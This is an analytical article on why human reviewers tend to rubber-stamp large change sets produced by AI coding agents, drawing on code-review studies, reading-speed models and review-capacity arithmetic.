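# Reviewer attention limits and the rubber-stamping of large agent-generated change sets

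## What human approval of an agent's change set is meant to do

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a computer program before it takes effect. In the formal version that Fagan set out in 1976, a group went through the code line by line in long meetings. Most teams now review informally, using software that displays the change and collects comments. The author is increasingly not a person but a coding agent, an AI system that takes a task in ordinary language, edits the program's files, runs its tests and returns finished work, sometimes thousands of lines long. A person then decides whether to accept the work. Rubber-stamping means approving a change that the reviewer would have approved even if it were bad, and the worry is that large batches of agent work push reviewers towards it.

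### From task to approval

A program's source code is kept in a repository, a shared store of files and their history. The agents discussed here work on a copy and leave the shared version unchanged. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a typical arrangement. GitHub, a site that hosts code for many software projects, gives its agent Copilot a temporary computing environment where it explores the code, edits it, and runs tests and linters (programs that flag suspicious or untidy code). The edits go onto a branch, a separate line of versions. Anthropic offers a similar cloud service for its agent, Claude Code, which clones the repository into an isolated virtual machine, does the task and pushes a branch for the user to review. The user can watch and steer the work, or close the browser tab while it continues. Several tasks can run in parallel, each on its own branch.

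A change set is all the edits that an agent submits together for approval. On GitHub, agents usually submit it as a pull request, a page that proposes the change and lets other people discuss it. The change becomes part of the shared codebase only when somebody merges it. Since March 2026, Copilot has also been able to finish its work on a branch and let the user read the whole change and ask for revisions before opening a pull request, as GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains.

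The reviewer mostly reads a diff, a line-by-line display of what the change adds, removes or alters. Suppose an online shop ships orders for free above a certain sum. The diff might show an old line that tests whether the order total is greater than 50 and a new line that tests whether it is at least 50. Anyone who can read code will see what changed, but the diff doesn't show whether the shop wanted to give free shipping at exactly 50. To find that out, the reviewer turns to the description, a short text on what the change does and why, and to any linked record of the original request. The reviewer also gets test results. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), which announced the release of its agent Codex, promised citations of terminal logs and test outputs so that users could trace each step the agent had taken, but still called it "essential" for users to review all the code by hand before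 integrating it.

The agent itself produces much of the material that supports a review. Claude Code generates the pull request's title and description, and agents often write some of the tests. A reviewer who relies on the description and passing tests is therefore partly relying on the agent's own account of its work.

GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* recommends going through the files one at a time and marking each as "Viewed", which collapses the file and advances a progress bar. The reviewer then chooses to comment, approve or request changes. An approval looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour reading or four seconds. GitHub enforces some independent review, meaning review by someone who neither wrote the change nor directed the agent that wrote it. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and whoever assigned Copilot to an issue cannot approve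 the resulting pull request. But repository owners and administrators can merge a change that nobody has approved, and a reviewer's request for changes blocks a merge only if the repository's rules make it binding.

### Reading afterwards, or watching live

The alternative is to supervise the agent while it works. The agent stops before it runs a command or modifies a file, and the person allows or refuses that action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, treats approving actions and approving change sets as separate safeguards. The distinction is sound because a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code. Even a careful review of the change set would miss such actions. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code,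 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

Developers seem to prefer reviewing an agent's work afterward to watching it run. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, and found that they rarely monitored a run in real time. The form of oversight they discussed most was review after the work was done. The interviewers suspect this was related to the size of the tasks, which the developers had kept small enough to check quickly at the end, so the habit may not suit an agent that runs for hours as well. *Rasoi* (2026), a study of a tool that draws the structural changes an agent has made, offers similar evidence from a small sample. Its participants returned to the tool mainly after a large modification or a failed debugging attempt,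 when they had to decide whether the code still matched what they intended.

Reviewing a finished change set has advantages over approving an agent's commands one at a time. The reviewer can choose when to do it, run the program, consult a colleague, and reject the whole change set before it reaches the shared code. A person answering permission prompts has no time for this, and a single command is poor evidence of whether the finished work will be right.

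The reviewer receives all of the agent's changes at once and was absent when the decisions behind them were made. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe developers as cognitively distant from the code they must review. One developer said of agent-written code, "my understanding of it is very surface level." Another compared it to reading somebody else's handwriting. When an agent goes back to fix one problem, it may also alter other places, and developers then feel they have to read the whole change again.

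### What review is for

Finding defects is the obvious purpose and the one practitioners name first. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared that expectation with what reviews produced at Microsoft. Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 people at work on reviews, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Among the programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their first reason for reviewing, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects. Of those 78 comments, 65 dealt with fairly simple logic errors, such as a wrong condition, while six raised a high-level problem and five a security problem. The largest group of comments, at 29%, proposed improving working code through better practices, clearer wording, or the removal of unused parts.

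The share of comments about defects doesn't show whether reviewers miss most defects, because nobody knew how many defects the changes contained. The sample also included only discussions with at least two comments, which leaves out every change that a reviewer approved without comment. Bacchelli and Bird do establish that reviewers spent much of their visible effort on things other than defects, and their explanation is plausible. Reviewers said that understanding the change was the hardest part of the job, and programmers rated finding defects as the purpose that requires the most understanding. A reviewer can object to a variable's name without knowing what the program is for. If that explanation is right, finding defects in an agent's change set is especially hard, because the reviewer often has less context for it than for a colleague's change.

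Reviewers also check intent and design, meaning whether the change solves the right problem in a way that fits the rest of the system. This work seems to be a growing part of review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the question, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some of the shift is welcome, because AI tools remove small errors before review, but some is forced on reviewers who no longer have time to read every line.

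Review also spreads knowledge. A programmer who reads a colleague's change learns how that part of the system works, and the colleague may learn from the comments. Bacchelli and Bird found only 12 comments of this kind, but they had expected few because such learning is seldom written down. One manager told them that explaining code to one's peers raised its quality, and that the process perhaps mattered more than the result. That benefit depends on an author who can explain the code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of respondents said they encountered authors who could not explain or justify a change more often than they had before AI-assisted writing, and 26% said less often.

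Accountability is harder to measure. An approval attaches a person's name to a change, and other people assume that this person can answer for it. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described meetings where people make decisions "that rely on you knowing exactly how this code works". If the reviewer approved the change without reading it, the organization still knows whom to ask, but the approval doesn't mean that person can answer.

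### When an approval carries information

Review can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. A reviewer might learn a lot from reading changes, for example, and never stop a bad one. Approval works as a gate to the extent that the reviewer approves bad changes less often than good ones. If the reviewer approves both at the same rate, approval is no evidence that a change is good.

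Suppose an agent submits 1,000 changes and 10% of them are bad, meaning a fully informed team would not want them merged. A reviewer rejects 60% of the bad changes and 5% of the good ones, so the team merges 40 bad changes and 855 good ones. Bad changes then make up 4.5% of the 895 merged. Review has cut the rate by more than half, but it has also sent back 45 good changes. If the reviewer approved everything, the rate would stay at 10%.

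| Reviewer's behaviour | Bad changes approved (of 100) | Good changes approved (of 900) | Bad share of approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 60% of bad and 5% of good changes | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Approves everything | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Rejects one change in ten at random | 90 | 810 | 10% |

The reviewer in the last row rejects almost as many changes as the selective one, 100 against 105, but chooses them at random and achieves nothing. A rejection rate is therefore no proof of scrutiny. Careful review can also produce a high approval rate, since a reviewer who receives excellent work should approve nearly all of it.

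Suppose a share b of changes is bad, and the reviewer approves a share m of the bad changes and a share g of the good ones. The bad share among approved changes is then b·m / (b·m + (1 − b)·g). When m equals g, this simplifies to b, the bad share before review.

The same arithmetic applies when a reviewer treats passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, a shortcut that Dhanorkar and colleagues observed. If the agent submits only work that passes its tests, such a reviewer approves all of it, so the approval adds nothing to the tests, though the tests themselves may have helped a lot earlier.

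In one measured case, human approval of live permission prompts did little to separate dangerous commands from safe ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they receive. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt had been replaced by a plainly dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. If both rates applied to the same people, a stream of commands that was 10% dangerous would still be about 9% dangerous after approval. This is only an illustration, since the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic checker. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so people who approve nearly every command may still object to something larger. These figures do not establish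 whether they do so when reviewing a finished change set.

### Three approvals that look alike

Now take a single approved pull request with no comments on it. At least three different things may have happened.

The reviewer may have read the change carefully and found nothing to object to. Review has then worked as intended, but the record looks no different than if the reviewer had neglected to read the change.

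A reviewer may also have deliberately chosen not to read closely. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that the right depth depends on what happens if the change breaks, how long the code will live and how many people need to understand it. A throwaway prototype needs less attention than a payment system. Newman and colleagues found that such choices are common. When asked how they allocated their attention, 57% of respondents reported being selective about what they looked at within a pull request, and 36% reported assessing risk to decide how much attention to give. Such a reviewer would miss a hidden fault in a change that looked harmless, so their approval of that change gives little assurance. The checking happens earlier, when changes are sorted by risk, and the policy works only as well as that sorting.

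Alternatively, the reviewer may have approved the change by reflex. They saw a familiar kind of change from a familiar source and clicked approve, without reading it or deciding that it didn't need to be read. One developer Newman and colleagues interviewed said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs".

In practice, these cases overlap. Some reviewers mean to read properly and run out of time; in the same survey, 35% said that at least half the time their review was less thorough than they wanted. The record does not show which case applies. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Habituation at the Gate*, which found that reviewers on GitHub approved more agent-written changes as they gained experience. The reviewers might have correctly learned to trust the agents more, yielded to the pressure of a backlog, or stopped looking out of habituation, a decline in scrutiny after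 repeated exposure to changes that turned out to be acceptable. A fall in the number of comments fits habituation, but better code would also draw fewer comments, and the study had no direct measure of code quality. Finding out how a reviewer treats bad changes requires knowing which changes were bad, either from what happened later or from seeded defects, which are known faults deliberately placed in the code.

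When an agent submits a large change set, under what conditions is a human reviewer less likely to approve a bad change than a good one? What can a team do to widen that difference as agents produce more code than its reviewers have time to read?

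## How change size and reading speed affect the defects reviewers find

The size of a change and the time a reviewer spends on it are easy to record, and advice about both predates coding agents by decades. In the inspections that grew out of Fagan's work, each team member read the code alone and noted suspected defects before the group meeting, and the author made the repairs afterwards. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, report that a typical release of Lucent Technologies' telephone switching software added or changed about half a million lines and could require roughly 1,500 inspections, each with four, five or more people. That is about 330 lines per inspection. The usual advice was to read no faster than about 200 lines an hour.

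Reviewers found most defects while reading the code alone, although many people had believed that most came to light in the inspection meeting. Porter and colleagues cite one later estimate that teams first noticed about 25% of defects at the meeting, and a case study of 50 design inspections that put the figure near 5%. People also review pull requests alone, so the old evidence on reading still matters even though few teams hold the meetings.

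*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) recounts that Fagan measured inspection results by found-defect density (the number of defects found per thousand lines of code) and detection rate (the share of all defects that inspection caught). Only the detection rate shows how much reviewers miss. Found-defect density is much easier to obtain because nobody has to know how many defects the code contained, and the best-known study of review size relied on it.

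### The Cisco study

That study ended in May 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's teleconferencing software, before it entered the shared code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarizes data from 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear Software, which sold the review tool Cisco was using, did the analysis. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that these were lightweight reviews of production code, with no meetings, printouts or stopwatches.

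The article's advice has been widely repeated:

- Review no more than 200 lines at a time, with 400 as the absolute maximum.
- Read more slowly than 300 to 500 lines an hour. Above 1,000, the article suggests, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all.
- Stop after 60 minutes, or 90 at the most.

Cisco's developers can't have been following the recommended 400-line limit themselves. The 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines per review, which is more than three times the limit. Even if a few enormous reviews raised that average, at least two thirds of the code must have gone through in reviews over the limit, because 2,500 reviews of 400 lines each would have covered only a million lines.

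*Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post that works through the full account, gives details that the summary omits. The tool's defect records were too unreliable to use, so the analysts picked 300 reviews at random and read the discussions. They counted as a defect any code change that would not have happened without the review, even a better variable name. The reviews found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines, but 61% of the reviews found none.

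In the study, reviewers who read faster than 450 lines an hour had a below-average defect density in 87% of cases. This is a share of reviews, so it does not mean that slower reviewers find 87% of defects. The figure is also less striking than it seems, because a review that finds nothing is below average by definition. If the speed figures come from the same sample, at least 61% of all reviews, fast and slow, were below average.

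The time limit has less evidence behind it than the other two. The article divides 400 lines by 400 lines an hour to get one hour, then notes that this agrees with a general belief that concentration falls off after 60 to 90 minutes. The full account does report a drop in effectiveness after about an hour. But nobody assigned developers to long or short reviews, or to large or small changes, so the people who read quickly may have been reading easy code.

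### What a fall in found-defect density can show

Smart Bear's main chart plots the density of defects found against the number of lines under review, and density drops steeply above 200 lines. But density is defects divided by lines, so it can fall even when reviewers find just as many defects per review. A reviewer who finds three defects in every change, whatever its size, would find 30 per thousand lines in a 100-line change and 3 per thousand in a 1,000-line change.

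If reviewers spend roughly the same time on every change, the number of defects they find stays roughly level, so defect density must fall as changes get larger. The Cisco data roughly fit this pattern. According to the full account, reviewers found about 15 defects an hour, and 94% of reviews stayed below 20 an hour regardless of size.

El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software*, exposed the same flaw in research on how large the parts of a program should be. For years, researchers had plotted faults per line against the size of a component and concluded that there was an ideal size. Their recommendations ranged from fewer than 100 statements to 877 lines, and one of them was 200 to 400 lines in any programming language. El-Emam and colleagues used an older formula to show what such a plot produces when faults and size have nothing to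 do with each other. If faults have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and size has mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂, the correlation between faults per line and size is approximately

−μ₁σ₂ / √(μ₁²σ₂² + μ₂²σ₁²).

This correlation is always negative. When faults and size vary by the same proportion of their means, it is about −0.71, which most readers would take for a strong effect.

They then tested directly whether faults rise sharply once a class, the basic unit of an object-oriented program, passes a certain size. In two C++ systems and one Java system, using four measures of size, they found no such threshold. They studied where faults occur, not which ones reviewers notice, so the result doesn't rule out a limit on how much a person can review. It does show that a bend in a fault-density curve is poor evidence for such a limit.

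Smart Bear's chart of defect density against reading speed has a version of the same problem. Speed is lines divided by hours, and density is defects divided by lines, so adding lines to a review moves its point right and down. The blog post *Plotting artifacts when the axis involves lines of code* describes how easily such trends arise when lines of code appear on both axes, and calls fault density perhaps the most common case.

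A falling density curve still shows that the number of defects found grows more slowly than the number of lines. If defects were evenly spread through the code and reviewers caught a constant share of them, density would be flat. But the curve can't show why density falls. Reviewers may be tired or in a hurry, or large changes may contain fewer defects per line, as they would if much of the code had only been moved from one file to another.

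A small model, with invented numbers, shows how far hurry alone can go. Suppose that the chance of noticing a defect depends only on reading speed:

detection rate = 1 − exp(−k/v),

where v is the speed in lines per hour and k is a constant that stands for the skill of the reviewer and the difficulty of the code. The formula follows if every further moment spent on a line gives the same chance of catching a defect that the reviewer has not yet noticed. Let k be 200, let the code contain 20 defects per thousand lines, and give the reviewer one hour for any change.

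| Lines in the change | Defects present | Defects found | Detection rate | Found per 1,000 lines | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 2.5 | 63% | 12.6 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 8 | 3.1 | 39% | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.6 | 18% | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 3.9 | 5% | 1.0 | 76.1 |

Defects found per line fall by more than nine tenths between the 200-line change and the 4,000-line change, even though the model assumes that reviewers never tire. The person who reviews 4,000 lines still finds more defects in total, so their review might look more diligent, with more comments and corrections, but it leaves 76 defects in the change.

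In this model, limiting the size of each change helps only if the reviewer also spends more time reading. If the 4,000 lines are split into 20 changes and the reviewer spends three minutes on each, they still find 3.9 defects. If they spend an hour on each, or 20 hours in total, they find about 51 of the 80. The practical value of the Cisco rule therefore depends on whether reading more slowly actually causes reviewers to find more defects, and on whether a large change is harder to review even when the reviewer spends proportionately longer on it.

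### Evidence on reading speed

The best evidence on speed comes from the Personal Software Process (PSP), a training method in which programmers review their own work and log every defect they find, in review or later in testing. The defects logged after review give an estimate of how many the review missed, which the Cisco data lacked. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of PSP data, covering 371 and 246 programs. They found that review speed affected the share of defects removed, even after allowing for the programmer's ability and other differences. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, programmers found nearly two thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half of those in code reviews.

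The 63% in the model is therefore plausible for a careful reader. It may be too high for agent-written code, though, because PSP programmers were reading programs they had just written and understood. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which also draws on PSP courses, found that personal design review caught only 53% of the defects programmers had introduced during design, even though they knew the work and read it slowly.

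Industrial inspections provide similar evidence. In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) examined 340 reviews at a Lucent site in Nuremberg, 101 of them code reviews. They estimated how the size of the reviewed item and the hours reviewers spent preparing affected the number of defects found. For code, an increase of one standard deviation in preparation time (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with 0.56 standard deviations more defects found. The direct effect of size was 0.13 and not statistically significant. Reviewers did prepare longer for larger components, but preparation time levelled off as size grew, and Laitenberger and colleagues suspected fatigue was the reason.

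Those reviewers were not reading slowly either. The median code component had 1,450 lines, and the usual team of three reviewers typically spent two to eight hours in total on preparation. Even if they spent eight, each reviewer would have had less than three hours to read the component, a pace of more than 500 lines an hour.

A correlation between review time and defects found can be misleading, because writing up a defect takes time and a reviewer who happens to receive bad code will spend longer on it. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) made this point about their own data in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, and so left preparation time out of their statistical model. Its correlation with defects found was only 0.26. Laitenberger and colleagues knew of the objection, but their model can't address it because it allows effort to influence defects and not the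 reverse. Kemerer and Paulk's controls help more because they include the programmer's ability, the most obvious thing that could produce both slow reading and good results. Settling the question would take an experiment that sets how long each person reads, and none of these studies did that.

Porter and colleagues randomly assigned how inspections were organized in an experiment covering 88 inspections over 18 months at Lucent, on a project that produced more than 55,000 new lines of C++. They varied the number of reviewers (one, two or four), the number of separate teams (one or two), and whether the author had to repair the defects found by one team before the next began. None of these factors made a significant difference to the defects found. Partway through, they stopped using one-person, single-session inspections because these were finding the fewest defects, which left only a handful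 of those inspections to compare.

The main factors that explained the results were the size of the code, its function within the program, and who reviewed it. A model with those factors accounted for about half of the variation. Two of the eleven regular reviewers differed enough from the others to affect the results individually. Reviewers found more defects in larger units, as expected if those units contain more, but the correlation was 0.4, which left much of the variation unexplained. The finding favours choosing the right reviewer and improving how that person reads over adding another reviewer.

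### Evidence on change size

Reviewers can find more defects in a larger change while catching a smaller share of those it contains. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014) modelled reviews in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* and found that larger changes took longer to review and yielded more defects. They could not tell from their records how many defects the reviewers had missed, because that requires knowing beforehand which defects the code contains.

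Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) seeded defects in code changes for *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. Fifty people completed the experiment, 46 of them professional developers. Each reviewed three changes to a text editor that none of them had worked on. The first change was 31 lines long, and the other two, of 233 and 490 lines, followed in random order. Reviewers had no time limit. The table shows the published averages, along with detection rates and speeds calculated from them.

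| Change | Defects present | Average found | Detection rate | Average time | Speed (lines per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 lines | 3 | 1.76 | 59% | 8.5 minutes | about 220 |
| 233 lines | 10 | 3.50 | 35% | 26.9 minutes | about 520 |
| 490 lines | 9 | 3.16 | 35% | 23.9 minutes | about 1,230 |

From the smallest change to the largest, Fagan's two measures fall by very different amounts. The density of defects found drops from 57 to 6 per thousand lines, roughly ninefold, while the detection rate falls by about two fifths. Density alone would greatly overstate the decline in reviewers' effectiveness, because the small change also had far more defects per line to find.

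The overall rates compare different defects, some of which may have been harder to find. Baum and colleagues therefore planted the same kind of mistake, two swapped arguments in a function call, in both a small and a large change. They analysed the participants in two groups of 25, according to whether the relevant large change came first or second. In each group, 19 people caught the mistake in the small change. The large change contained two such mistakes, and eight to ten people per group caught each one. The same people reviewed both changes, so differences in skill can't explain the gap.

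Tiredness seems unlikely to explain this, even though everybody did the small review first. Participants caught these mistakes about as often when the large change was their last review as when it came straight after the warm-up, whereas fatigue that builds up over a session should have made the last review worse.

The experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of speed. Participants read the larger changes two to six times as fast as the small one, because nobody made them slow down. Review time was also the strongest predictor of how many defects a participant found, with roughly one extra defect for every additional 15 minutes spent over the three reviews. It accounted for about 28% of the variation between participants.

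The illustrative model, with k still at 200, predicts detection rates of 60%, 32% and 15% at these speeds. The first two are close to the real results, partly by luck. The third is far too low, probably because the 490-line change contained a lot of moved code, which reviewers can safely skim. The 233-line change was algorithmically harder, but a limit based on line count treats it as half the work of the 490-line change.

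Larger changes seem to make defects especially hard to find when the reviewer has to connect several places in the code. The swapped arguments, for example, are noticeable only when the reviewer compares the call with the definition. Based on the averages, people found 76% of such defects in the small change and 35% and 21% in the two larger ones. For defects visible in one place, the rates were 50%, 35% and 41%. These figures are weak evidence because they again mix defects of different difficulty, and the small change had only one defect that required connecting several places.

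Baum and colleagues tested working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, by having 45 participants remember letters while doing arithmetic. Participants with higher scores tended to find more of the scattered defects, though the correlation was modest at 0.24. Scores had practically no relation to how many of the other defects they found. A high score seemed necessary for finding many scattered defects but didn't guarantee it, and time spent on the review still mattered more.

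*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes a finding by dos Santos and Nunes (2017), based on records from real projects, that larger changes harmed every outcome they treated as an indication of effective review. These indications are weaker evidence than a count of planted defects, but they come from reviews that people were doing anyway.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) is the largest attempt to follow missed bugs. It covers 330,343 pull requests from 182 GitHub projects, all of which changed more than one file. The study treated a later bug fix involving the same file as a sign that review had missed something. The risk of such a fix was lowest for pull requests of around ten files and higher for both very small and very large ones. Each additional file in a pull request cut the odds that a given file would receive any comment by about 8.7%.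 If that rate holds throughout, ten more files cut the odds by about 60%.

The higher risk for small pull requests conflicts with the view that smaller changes are always safer. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may give the reviewer too little context. People may also often make small changes in bug-prone files, which then need fixing again whoever reviews them. The measure is also imprecise. More than half of the files in the data were later changed in a bug fix, and some of those bugs must have been unrelated to the reviewed change. The result on attention is more trustworthy because Rahman and colleagues could observe comments directly, although a reviewer who leaves no comment may still have read the file.

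### How far the rule applies to agent-written code

The evidence for a causal effect is strongest for reading time per line. Kemerer and Paulk found an effect after controlling for ability, preparation mattered more than size in Nuremberg, and the mechanism is obvious. A controlled experiment supports the claim that large changes are harder to review, but part of that effect, and conceivably most of it, comes from people reading large changes faster. The rest probably comes from the difficulty of relating distant pieces of code to each other.

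The range of 200 to 400 lines is a convention. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers missed nearly two thirds of the defects in the 233-line change, which is within that range. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* reports that most open-source projects have no fixed upper limit and that there is very little quantitative guidance on the subject. It mentions a developer who put the limit for a good review at 50 lines. A team can reasonably choose 400 as a house rule, since any limit discourages 4,000-line changes, but nothing in the evidence suggests that a review turns from good to bad at that point.

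The limit of 60 to 90 minutes is also based more on convention than on evidence, though reviewers' performance does seem to decline during a session. Participants in the experiment spent an average of 30 minutes on whichever large change they reviewed first and 21 minutes on the next, and the average number of defects they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. They may have been tired or eager to finish. Either way, the drop in defects found came with less time spent reading, which a time limit would not have prevented.

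None of these studies used code written by an agent. The effect of hurried reading should carry over, because a person who spends a second on a line is unlikely to understand it, whoever wrote it. The specific numbers are less likely to apply. Someone reviewing an agent's work is usually more like the participants reading an unfamiliar text editor than the PSP programmers checking their own programs, so 200 lines an hour may be too fast. If the agent's tests have already removed the simple errors, more of the remaining defects may be the scattered kind that people miss in large changes. Review would then need to be slower still, but this is a guess about the mix of defects that these experiments cannot test.

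Agent output can also contain repetitive code that needs little attention, so a line count may overstate the work as easily as understate it. A team would do better to record how long its reviewers spend on each kind of change than to rely on a single line limit. At the traditionally assumed rate of 200 lines an hour, a 4,000-line agent-written change would take a reviewer 20 hours.

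## How much review time agent output would need, and how much there is

Few reviewers have 20 hours for one change. The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spent six to ten hours a week on review, so a 4,000-line change would take up two or three weeks of that time. Developers would probably like to do less. The DX newsletter article *what are code reviews even for* cites earlier research by DX, which sells productivity data to software teams. Developers in that research ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on review, or just under three hours of a 40-hour week.

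### The arithmetic of a backlog

The reading time that a team's changes require each week is

demand = changes per week × lines per change ÷ review speed,

and the time the team has for it is

capacity = reviewers × hours each can spend on review per week.

Rereading counts towards demand. If a reviewer sends a change back and then reads the whole new version, its lines count twice.

Suppose eight developers can each spend eight hours a week on review, a total of 64 hours. Together they produce 100 changes a week of 200 lines each. At 400 lines an hour, reviewing these takes 50 hours, which leaves 14 to spare. Now suppose their output grows as it has at Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of diffs (Meta's name for submitted changes) per developer rose by 51% in a year, and attributes more than 80% of that rise to AI agents.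 Over the same year, the number of significant lines of code in each diff landed by a person rose by 105.9%.

| | Changes per week | Lines per change | Hours needed | Hours available | Shortfall per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 200 | 50 | 64 | none |
| 51% more changes | 151 | 200 | 76 | 64 | 12 |
| Changes also 106% longer | 151 | 412 | 156 | 64 | 92 |

The last row multiplies Meta's two growth figures, which is valid only if both apply to the same kind of change. If they do, the amount of code to read has roughly tripled in a year. The team falls another 92 hours behind every week because each week brings just as much new code. After ten weeks, it would need more than 14 weeks to clear the backlog, even if nobody submitted anything else.

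Waits get longer well before demand reaches capacity, because changes arrive in bunches and some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, which has a single reviewer, random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average wait before a review starts is

average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u),

where u is demand divided by capacity. At 80% of capacity, a change waits for the length of four reviews. At 95%, it waits for 19, so increasing output by less than a fifth makes the wait nearly five times as long. At 100%, the formula has no finite answer. A real team has several reviewers and can put urgent changes first, which shortens some waits, but the steep rise near full capacity remains.

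Backlogs don't grow forever in practice, because people notice them and respond. They can spend more hours on review, hold back new work, read faster, or let some changes through without a human reader. Reading faster is the easiest to do without anyone noticing, because the missed defects turn up later, if at all. To finish the work in the last row of the table in 64 hours, the eight developers would have to read about 970 lines an hour. In the illustrative model from the discussion of reading speed, that would cut their detection rate from 39% to 19%. They would also be reading three times as much code, so the number of defects they miss each week would roughly quadruple.

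### An extreme case

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes a change far too large for any team to read. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Anthropic's Claude translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

At 400 lines an hour, reading 535,000 lines once takes about 1,340 hours, or 33 weeks of full-time work. A reviewer who spends six to ten hours a week on review, which Newman and colleagues found typical, would need from two and a half to more than four years. The line count is for the Zig original, and the Rust version may be longer or shorter, but no plausible difference would make the review feasible.

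The supervising engineer cannot have read the translation line by line in those 11 days. Even reading around the clock would have meant covering 2,000 lines an hour, twice the speed at which, according to the Cisco advice, a reviewer isn't really looking. Any well-founded confidence in the whole program at that point had to come mostly from evidence other than line-by-line reading.

A translation allows for more of that evidence than most projects do. The old program already defines what the new one should do, so a team can run both on the same inputs and compare the results, and can often reuse the old program's tests. The reviewer can then concentrate on whether those tests cover enough and on where the two languages differ. When an agent writes a new feature, there is no earlier program to compare it with, so somebody has to judge whether the behaviour is right, and 535,000 lines would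 be much more worrying.

### Longer waits and more reviewers

At ordinary companies, the increase in code is smaller, and some of the pressure on review has caused delays. Adams and colleagues report that Meta's reviewers now get to a smaller share of diffs within 24 hours and that some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. They cite these figures as the reason for building a system that approves low-risk changes automatically, so they had a reason to stress the problem, but the figures come from Meta's own records.

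The broadest evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Because firms adopted coding agents at different times, Chen and Stratton compared changes in output and review at firms that had adopted agents with changes over the same period at firms that had not. They assumed that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms, adopting agents increased lines added by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

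A November version extends the data to August 2026 and covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes its results. In this version, lines rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%. The time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer and the active review that followed lengthened by similar percentages. Comments per change rose by 38.6%.

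In a steady queue, the average number of open items equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item stays open. If 36% more pull requests arrive and each takes 56% longer to be approved, about twice as many are waiting for approval at any moment. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from the software-testing company CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit, describes a similar build-up of unfinished work. Between the first quarter of 2026 and August, the typical daily number of automated test runs on branches for unfinished features rose by 40%, but most teams were not delivering faster.

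Chen and Stratton estimate, according to Woodruff, that the firms in the Jellyfish data also spent 43.4% more labour on reviewing and 22.7% less on coding. The number of lines rose by 44%, so the average firm seems to have kept about the same review time per line, which was the most important factor in the older studies of inspection. Labour per pull request rose by only about 6%, while active review time rose by 58.5%, so most of the latter increase is probably calendar time during which the change went back and forth between author and reviewer. These are rough calculations from averages, and some firms may have done much worse.

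Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to a flood of code by rubber-stamping it, but he withdrew the claim after reading the November version. He now thinks review works as a safeguard under heavy load. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, which fits his view. But he points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor measure of outages. Longer reviews with more comments don't prove that reviewers catch the same share of defects as before, because reviewers may need more time and ask more questions simply because the code is harder to follow.

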